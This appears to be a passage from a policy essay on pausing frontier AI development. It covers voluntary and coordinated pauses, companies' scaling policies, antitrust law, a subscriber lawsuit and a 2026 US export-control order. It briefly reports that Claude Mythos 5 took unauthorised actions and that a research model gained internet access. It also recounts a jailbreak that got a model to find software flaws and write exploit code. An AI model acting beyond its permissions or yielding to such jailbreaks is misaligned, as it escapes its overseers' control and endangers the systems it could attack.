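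Each of these halts also had a fairly narrow target. Even so, when *Nature* reprinted the 1974 letter, it left out a word, and the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson took offence because the altered letter seemed to ban research he had been doing for years. An order to stop training "dangerous" models would invite much worse disputes over what it covered.

Outsiders could also see whether people were complying. Fredrickson observes that scientists normally have to publish a discovery to get credit for it, so a biologist who broke the moratorium would have gained little by keeping the result secret. He Jiankui hid his work, but then announced it himself. Anyone at an airport can see whether an airliner is flying. Nuclear inspectors can count fuel rods, and bank supervisors can demand the accounts. Outsiders can see whether an AI company has released a model, but a training run is easy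 to hide. The grounding of the MAX is therefore a much better precedent for withdrawing a released model than for halting a training run.

AI also leaves less time for review. The NIH guidelines came 23 months after Berg's letter, and the review of the MAX took 20 months. Anthropic reported in June that the length of task models can finish alone was doubling every four months. At that rate, it would grow 32-fold in 20 months. A country that halted its developers for that long while others continued could fall far behind.

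The FAA shows how quickly a regulator can act when a statute already gives it the power. Perez notes that Congress has not passed a comparable law for stopping AI. But the FAA acted only after 346 people had died in two similar crashes, and it knew that grounding the plane would end the danger. Someone who thinks the first serious AI accident could be irreversible will want a regulator that can act on the kind of evidence Berg had in 1974, when nobody had been hurt. The same power would have let a regulator stop recombinant DNA research, which turned out to be safe.

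Cambridge dealt with that risk by putting the question to residents who had no stake in the research, and after six months they let it resume. One city's experience can't prove that lay people would judge AI as calmly, but it is evidence against assuming that they would ban whatever frightened them. The ordinance applied to private companies, which the NIH could not regulate, but only inside the city limits, so a company could still run a banned experiment in the next town.

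## May a developer decide on its own?

A company can halt its own experiments without a law telling it to, but it has no right to halt anyone else's. Customers can hold it to their contracts and shareholders can complain about the financial cost, but neither can normally demand that it build a more powerful model.

The argument about unilateral pauses is mostly about whether a company that says AI is moving too fast, and is free to stop, has a good excuse for waiting for anyone else.

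### Sacks's challenge

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, argued that the leading developers could slow down on their own. He did so in a post on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown (Townhall, 2026). "You guys are the frontier", he told Amodei and Altman. He said their companies had a duopoly on the most capable models and were themselves claiming that their lead was growing, so they could slow down without an antitrust waiver, a new regulator or evaluators to police their smaller competitors. He thought slowing down would also be good business, because a damaging cyberattack could leave them liable and customers dislike unpredictable models. He added that making their preferred rules a condition of slowing down would look like blackmail.

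The companies usually reply that a developer that stopped alone would fall behind and change little. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its frontier safety framework, gives the fullest version of this argument. It says that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

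Sacks is right that a company is free to stop, and his argument is a good answer to any company that blames Washington for its release schedule. But whether stopping would help depends on how long the company stops and how close its rivals are. In November Amodei put the usual gap between American developers at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

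Suppose one company is two months ahead of its American rival and nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer, and anyone who keeps working progresses at the usual pace. If the leader stops alone for six weeks, it still leads, but if it stops for six months, its American rival passes it. If both American companies stop for six months, they stay in the same order and still lead the Chinese developer. The companies' reply is therefore a reasonable argument against a long halt by one of them, but a poor argument against a short one. Sacks's argument works best for a halt by both leaders, but he also dismisses the antitrust waiver that might let them arrange one. Without it, they would have to stop separately, each hoping the other did the same.

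Anthropic's history suggests that a company can survive a delay of several months. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. This year it held back Mythos from February to June, and Amodei wrote in October that it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic is still one of the leaders. However, these were delays to release, and a company can keep training while it holds back a finished model. OpenAI also released ChatGPT while Anthropic was holding back the first Claude, which gives some support to the claim that stopping alone changes little.

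A lone pause might still influence rivals. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a mathematical model of a race between two players, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, both players would like to pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage. A visible pause by one might reassure the other. In another outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to believe that losing control of AI would be worse for it than it had thought. Cutting off its chips doesn't have the same effect. If the model is right, a developer that stops because of something alarming may do more good by publishing what it found than by stopping.

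### Asking others to slow down while releasing new models

In his post, Sacks also alleges bad faith, an accusation many people share. Vice-President JD Vance said it felt "a little bit weird" that AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and that it came across as "a bit of a Trojan horse". TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* added that none of the companies supporting Amodei's September proposal had named a model that the proposal would delay. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models that month, and Anthropic released another ten days after the essay.

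Philosophers have written a lot about whether people may blame others for something they do themselves. In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), G. A. Cohen distinguished two replies that can silence a critic without disputing what the critic says: "you do it too" and, roughly, "you helped to bring it about". R. Jay Wallace developed the usual explanation of why the first reply works, which is that hypocrites exempt themselves from criticism they direct at others, and so deny that everyone has equal standing. Patrick Todd instead holds that people lose the standing to blame when they aren't really committed to the value they appeal to.

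On Wallace's account, Anthropic would be a hypocrite if it condemned OpenAI for releasing models too quickly while releasing its own just as quickly. But Amodei mostly asks for a rule that would bind Anthropic too. A rich woman who votes for higher taxes isn't a hypocrite because she doesn't pay extra in the meantime. Her money alone would make little difference, and she is willing to pay when everyone else does.

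Todd's account is harder on the companies, because it raises the question of what they do when acting alone requires little sacrifice. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that the only step Anthropic took by itself in September was to let in outside evaluators, which allows others to check its work but doesn't slow it. In November it went a little further. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

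The gap between these figures doesn't prove insincerity. If waiting alone puts a company at a disadvantage, we should expect it to wait for less time alone than under a common rule. But Anthropic would be in a weak position to blame a rival that also waited only 14 days. Its rule also exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides which work counts.

Cohen's second reply is more damaging to Anthropic. The company says that it competes at the frontier partly to show others how to behave responsibly, but thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well. A rival that Anthropic criticised for hurrying could answer that it was hurrying because of Anthropic. A promise to obey a future law wouldn't undo Anthropic's contribution to the race. Still, the reply is a much better defence against Anthropic's blame than against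 its proposals, because someone who has helped to start a race has more reason than most to help end it.

All this concerns the standing to blame, and a warning isn't blame. A smoker may have no business scolding other smokers, but she is right if she says that cigarettes cause cancer. A speaker's motives don't determine whether a warning is true, either. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, the investment analyst Harrison Rolfes says that the leading companies are using safety to shield themselves from competition. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, thinks their talk weakens the political will to do something useful. Even if both are right, the next training run would be no less dangerous. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* sensibly takes Amodei at his word and looks for flaws in his proposal.

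Motives do matter when we have to rely on what someone tells us. Anybody can check the argument that a company achieves little by pausing alone, but only a few people can check a claim that an unreleased model is dangerous. Sacks admitted that he didn't know what the companies saw in their laboratories. It also isn't obvious whether the companies' interests lead them to exaggerate the danger or understate it. Talk of danger can advertise a product's power, but it can also frighten investors, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that the company's prospectus played the danger down. This is a reason to let outside evaluators see the evidence. Vance's Trojan horse accusation is easier to investigate. If the companies' proposed law would harm small competitors, as Sacks argued again in November, its text should show how, whatever Amodei's motives were for suggesting it.

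### Who inside a company can stop it?

When a company halts its work, a few people inside it usually make the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues set a demanding test for any company that says it can stop. It must name the person who can stop the work, give the date the arrangement takes effect, and publish measurable figures, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also have used or tested its power to stop, or admit that it hasn't. They admire the cord on Toyota's production lines, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without fear of punishment.

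The board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI used a different power in November 2023 when it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal authority to do this, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned in less than a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

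This was a fight over who should run the company, and a law firm's review later concluded that it had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It shows that a board's legal authority can have little effect if the people who do the work reject its decision, but not how staff would react if a board stopped a dangerous training run. Employees won't always side with an executive who wants to speed up development. Some at OpenAI and Anthropic now want to stop training new models, and a threat to resign could help them, as the staff's threat helped Altman.

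OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general accepted, the foundation's safety and security committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Under the company's April 2025 safety framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, executives decide, and the board can overrule them. The committee's power to stop a release is unusually explicit, but a dangerous model may do damage before release, during training or internal use.

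Under Anthropic's safety policy, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models and of interpreting the policy. The officer is under the board, whose safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. In April it gained the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026).

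The trust comes closest to having a veto when Anthropic wants to go ahead partly because its model would add little to the risk that other developers already create. The board and the trust must both approve the risk report behind such a decision, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In most other cases the trust would have to act through the directors it elects, which is a slow way to stop a training run.

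The seven founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on many matters, and thezvi reads the prospectus as letting them overrule the trust if employees join them. This control would help the founders defend a pause against impatient shareholders, but it also makes them harder to stop if they want to go ahead. thezvi also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety, though its members could presumably hire experts.

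Ordinary employees at Anthropic can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and those with regular clearance can read unredacted risk reports. That is much more than most companies offer. But an officer or executive decides what to do about a reported breach, whereas a worker at Toyota can stop the line first and explain afterwards.

### What the companies have promised

A company can also bind itself by promising in advance to stop. Anthropic did this in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind capabilities. Later versions changed both the promise and its exceptions.

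| Version | What Anthropic said about pausing | When it might not apply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | It would pause training if its safeguards fell behind | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | It would not train or release a model without adequate safeguards | A rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
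| 3.0, February 2026 | It would delay only in certain cases that depend on its rivals | Most cases in which careless rivals are close behind |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0, but it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too | It made no promise in those other cases |

The promise always had exceptions, and the one in the second version was broad enough to excuse Anthropic whenever a careless rival was close. But Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, say the company gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the pause commitment has a fair complaint, even if a footnote had always allowed for exceptions.

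An Anthropic executive quoted by Semafor defended the change by saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund describe a second reason. The old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger an expensive pause. They were unhappy about the new version at first, but came to prefer an honest statement of what Anthropic would do to a promise that it probably wouldn't keep. They acknowledge, though, that stopping because of the old promise would have sent a credible signal that the danger was serious, and might have pushed governments to act. A published report that calls the risk unacceptable is unlikely to have the same effect if the company carries on.

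Since February, Anthropic has promised to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or double the rate of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

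Neither promise covers the situation that Amodei says the industry is in, where companies are only a few months apart and some are less careful than others. This gap may soon matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated this autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought much of the speedup came from AI's help. The estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has reached its threshold, which compares the pace of progress in overall capabilities with what the pace would be without much help from AI. But it does make it harder to assume that the threshold is far off.

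Amodei made a simpler promise in November. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise doesn't mention competitors. It is consistent with the company's policy if he means that nobody could build AI safely, because a careful developer would then gain nothing by staying ahead. If he means only that Anthropic couldn't, then by the policy's reasoning Anthropic should sometimes carry on. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out that he was wrong.

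The other leading developers have conditions too. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026. In November it added safety cases and two reviews, one before a model moves from research to staff use and one before release.

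In its first framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would put development or deployment on hold or take other measures, such as more precise tests. In the February 2025 version, it added that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. By early 2025, all three companies' safety policies therefore included conditions about competitors' behaviour. Each condition is understandable by itself, but together they allow every company to cite another as the reason it hasn't stopped.

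### The pauses of 2026

Despite these conditions, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work twice this year. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) and TechRadar describe Anthropic's first pause, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's second.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
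| OpenAI, announced on 18 August | The July intrusion at Hugging Face, and the possibility that Astra had reached the Critical level | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | It lasted two weeks, though the largest planned run had to wait for more evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic, disclosed around the start of September | Two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions | Higher-risk reinforcement learning, outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, the company's own | The training pause lasted several weeks |
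| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited access to the internet | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Work resumed with no live internet access during frontier training |
| Anthropic, November to January | No incident; Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first | Pre-training of its next frontier model | Still in force |

In all four cases the company decided for itself. Press accounts don't name the official who made each decision or anyone who argued against it, so the accounts fall short of what Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for. OpenAI does now say that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

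In each of the first three pauses, something had gone wrong, or might have, and the company stopped work while it dealt with the problem. These pauses show that a frontier developer can stop for weeks without a law or an agreement with its rivals, but not that it would stop for months when its systems seemed to be working.

Anthropic's delay to pre-training is closer to what supporters of a slowdown have in mind, because no incident forced it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects and has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If the company really is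 improving its models twice as fast as a year ago, a six-week delay now gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. But the delay applies to pre-training, so Anthropic can still improve and sell its existing models. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Tech Trenches makes the best case for scepticism. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and outsiders may not see training begin in January. The company had also already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, which said it had recently put off pre-training a new model for more than a month. The prospectus listed this among the risks to investors, because safety measures could slow the company down and reduce its revenue. Five weeks later Amodei presented the delay as a higher standard of safety. Both descriptions can be true. Because a false statement in a prospectus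 carries legal risks, Anthropic very probably did move the date.

Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, although it's hard to say how the essay affected the price because index funds had to buy the shares that day. The rise is still some evidence that shareholders wouldn't punish a company for a six-week delay.

Anthropic may still extend the delay in January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). If Anthropic's embedded evaluators disagree with its decision, they can publish their reasons, but they can't order a longer delay.

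## May rival companies agree to slow down together?

If the leading companies paused together, none would fall behind the others, and they could pause for much longer than any of them could alone. But competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, and a deal among a few companies would affect many people who had no part in it.

### Why competitors want an agreement

The employees who signed July's statement wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", in the text that thezvi reproduces. Axios compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by letting the other down, although both would do better by cooperating. Suppose two developers, A and B, score each outcome by how much they would like it:

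| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A continues** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B pauses, A scores 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A scores 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. So A continues whatever B does, and B continues for the same reason. Each scores 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had paused.

An enforceable agreement can change this. If it imposes a 2-point penalty on any company that continues, A scores only 2 by continuing while B pauses, and −1 if both continue. A then does better by pausing, whatever B does.

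However, the companies may not need a penalty. If A is so afraid of an uncontrolled model that it values a lead over B at only 2, it will pause as long as it expects B to pause, so it needs reliable information about B. This matters legally because a penalty requires a contract, while outside evaluators could supply the information without any agreement between A and B.

The table leaves out developers that don't join, such as a Chinese company or an American start-up that thinks the danger is exaggerated. If the pause lasted long enough, one of them could overtake both A and B.

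The table also shows outcomes only for the companies. Two petrol stations on the same road face the same choices if "pause" means keeping prices high and "continue" means undercutting the other. Drivers are better off when the stations don't cooperate, and antitrust law exists largely to prevent such cooperation. An AI slowdown might be more like two motorists agreeing not to race through a town, but we can't tell from the companies' scores whether it is.

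### The coordinated pausing scheme

In 2023 two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit research organisation, worked out how a joint pause might run. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at finding software flaws or developing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already on sale, and publishes no related research.
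3. The other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably under outside supervision.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach a set level of safety, which might be stricter than the level that triggered the pause.

The pause that Alaga and Schuett propose is narrower than the moratorium that the Future of Life Institute's open letter requested in March 2023, because it takes effect only after a model fails a test. But they don't define a failure or a "similar" model, and the scope of the pause depends on both. If a model failed because of a training method that every laboratory uses, the pause might cover all frontier models.

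They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who enforces it:

| Version | What holds developers to it | Who checks | Who lets work resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Contracts with one outside auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
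| Required pausing | The law | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least, because a single developer that refuses to take part could cause severe harm. None of the pauses of 2026 went further, since none committed another company to stop. A contract would be firmer, but a company could still break it and pay the penalty if staying ahead was worth more than the penalty. They consider the mutual auditor close to the best compromise between what would be good and what might happen. In the long run they want a legal requirement, partly because only this version gives a democratic authority a part in the decision.

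The scheme also gives companies new ways to cheat. A leading company could raise a false alarm to hold back its competitors, and one that had fallen behind could do the same to catch up. Alaga and Schuett propose transparent testing and protection for whistleblowers. These would help against crude fraud, but less against a company that sincerely interprets every doubtful result in its own favour. Developers might also keep improving their methods on small models during the pause, then advance suddenly when it ended.

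### Is safety a defence?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts apply it in two ways. They condemn some agreements per se, or without examining their effects, including price fixing and "naked" limits on output, which do nothing except restrict competition. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

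An agreement to slow down could count as a limit on output. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would view the second promise very differently, but supporters of a pause need the first, because it is the one that would slow the race.

A good motive probably wouldn't make the agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition serves the public, and an industry can't exempt itself by showing that competition is harmful in its own case. A safety agreement can still be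 defended under the rule of reason if it improves competition, for instance when a common test lets customers compare products. But companies that agreed to slow down because going faster was dangerous would be making an argument close to the engineers'.

Companies have more freedom to exchange safety information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Reports of incidents and model vulnerabilities resemble such information. Discussing release dates, training budgets or the pace of development is much riskier.

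Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could reduce the antitrust risk by making separate commitments without discussing them, or by letting an auditor tell the others about a failed test. Using a go-between doesn't always protect companies, though. In 2013 a US federal court found that Apple had conspired with book publishers to raise e-book prices, although each publisher had signed its own contract with Apple. A mutual auditor might face the same accusation if each developer signed up only on the understanding that its rivals would too. The European Union has its own ban on agreements that restrict competition, so permission from the US government wouldn't by itself make an agreement legal there.

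American companies also have less official advice than they used to. The Biden administration withdrew the agencies' guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and its successor had not replaced them by July 2026, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of an investigation may deter even plainly beneficial collaboration, such as joint safety testing.

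### The request for a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate between the companies or at least make their talks possible. He wrote that the government needn't take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). He also argued that, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly, companies should voluntarily set standards together without waiting for regulation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

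Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for them, or for an antitrust exemption, before starting work. He and Amodei may have had different work in mind. OpenAI can test its own models and let in outside evaluators without anyone's permission. Amodei also wants the companies to limit their rate of progress, which antitrust law makes difficult. A waiver that lets the companies talk might not cover the limits they agree on.

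The companies later seem to have asked for more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from challengers.

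Officials from the Biden administration were sceptical too. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies don't need to coordinate to sell safe products, and that genuine safety collaboration is already legal. He is right about a company's own products, but a competitor's unsafe model could harm everyone, and no company can prevent that by being careful itself. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern.

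The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents unsigned answers to this question from a panel of antitrust experts surveyed in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. One respondent noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the agencies should weigh safety against competition, because the engineers' case arguably forbids it and advocates of other social goals would soon seek the same treatment. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

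Guidance is seriously limited because it binds only the agency that issues it. A court may find it persuasive, but private parties can still sue. Only Congress can create a new exemption that bars such suits.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok had already sued. They filed a proposed class action in federal court in California on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company. They say the four companies reached an illegal agreement when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he made them, and that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in a longer version of the Los Angeles Times article, adds that the plaintiffs trace the agreement to July's employee statement. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing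 down by itself.

The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. It doesn't have to be a signed document, but similar behaviour generally isn't enough. Executives who praise the same essay on the same day may just share an opinion. The July statement asked the government for help, and the Supreme Court lets competitors lobby together even for laws that would reduce competition. But Altman wrote that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*. The complaint uses similar terms to describe an agreement that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". The plaintiffs may find it harder to show what they lost, because Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models that month.

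The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and take the claims against it to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November a judge had refused to let it leave the joint case, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). That ruling doesn't decide whether the companies broke the law.

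### Would a lawful agreement be legitimate?

Suppose Congress granted the exemption and five companies agreed to halve their rate of progress. Each was already free to slow down alone, but slowing down together raises two objections that the companies' consent to each other's terms doesn't resolve. First, a hospital that wants a better model than one company offers can normally go to another, and the agreement would remove that option. Second, the companies would be deciding how much danger everyone else has to live with, because half speed might still be too fast.

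Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful laboratories in one country would set the limits for everybody. He argued that if AI is as important as they say, "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" can't write its rules. Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO and the OECD, agrees that developers need more time, and welcomed Amodei's appeal. But she doesn't think companies should decide how much risk society accepts when they profit from the product, and she asks whether antitrust law would treat their cooperation as cartel-like. She has the same worry about the standards body that Hassabis supports.

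Critics on the American right are harsher. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive safety rules would finish off new companies while established ones could afford to comply. It also says that Anthropic is paying Accenture, one of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years, which is a fair reason to question Accenture's independence. David Sacks's complaint is closer to regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. In August he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, answers that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That is true of airlines, for example, but a thriving industry can still be very hard for newcomers to enter.

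Supporters of coordination can reply that a safety standard, unlike a cartel, can be public and open to any company that meets it. ICLE, an American think tank that studies law and economics, asked the antitrust agencies to treat safety standards favourably as long as they are "open and nondiscriminatory". An open standard would let outsiders see what the companies had agreed and challenge any test that served no safety purpose.

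Openness doesn't prevent every abuse. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, which they could do because anyone could join. The proposal lost by four votes. The Supreme Court later held that the steel makers could be liable under antitrust law. In AI, aicentral points out, a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences whether and when a rival's model can pass it.

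What the companies agree to also matters. Under a safety checkpoint, a model with a certain dangerous skill must pass tests before its developer goes further, and a developer whose model passes can move as fast as it likes. A cap on computing power holds back even a developer that has proved its model safe. The checkpoint is therefore much easier to defend as a standard, while the cap looks more like a cartel's quota. But people who want a cap often want it because they don't trust the tests, and a checkpoint with poor tests will let dangerous models through.

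Amodei concedes in his essay that regulation is the most effective way to slow down, because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate. Ramos would prefer the government to call for the pause, which she thinks would remove much of the mistrust that an industry agreement creates.

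## What can the US government order today?

Congress has passed no law for stopping AI, so a president who wanted to order the pause Ramos would prefer would have to rely on laws made for other purposes. The Commerce Department did this on a smaller scale in June 2026. Its use of export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals, took two of Anthropic's models off the market for nearly three weeks.

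### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted organisations that defend computer systems. In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, "until further notice", and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

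The letter left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the ban also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. So the company shut off both models for everybody.

Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable into finding several software flaws and writing code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then ran its own tests and reported that several less capable models could find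 the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

If those tests are right, the order did very little to reduce the danger, since an attacker could have switched to another model. The government may have had a better reason that it kept secret, or it may have taken one jailbreak as a sign that worse ones would follow. Outsiders couldn't judge either possibility, because officials didn't publish their case.

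Anthropic objected to both the standard and the procedure. It suspected that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The FAA also grounded the 737 MAX without a hearing, but it acted under a statute and made its evidence public. Even if an emergency left no time for a hearing, Lutnick could have sent the order on Friday and the reasons on Monday.

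Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos to "certain trusted partners", according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). Fable had more safeguards but stayed under the ban, presumably because anyone could sign up for it. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. It stopped Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The department lifted its controls on Fable on 30 June, and users around the world had it back the next day.

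Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable future models and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It had worked with government testers for nearly two years and might have offered much of this anyway, but it was in a poor position to refuse while its best product was off the market. CyberScoop quotes Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, as welcoming the end of the ban but warning against making policy through ad hoc deals.

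### Why OpenAI held back GPT-5.6

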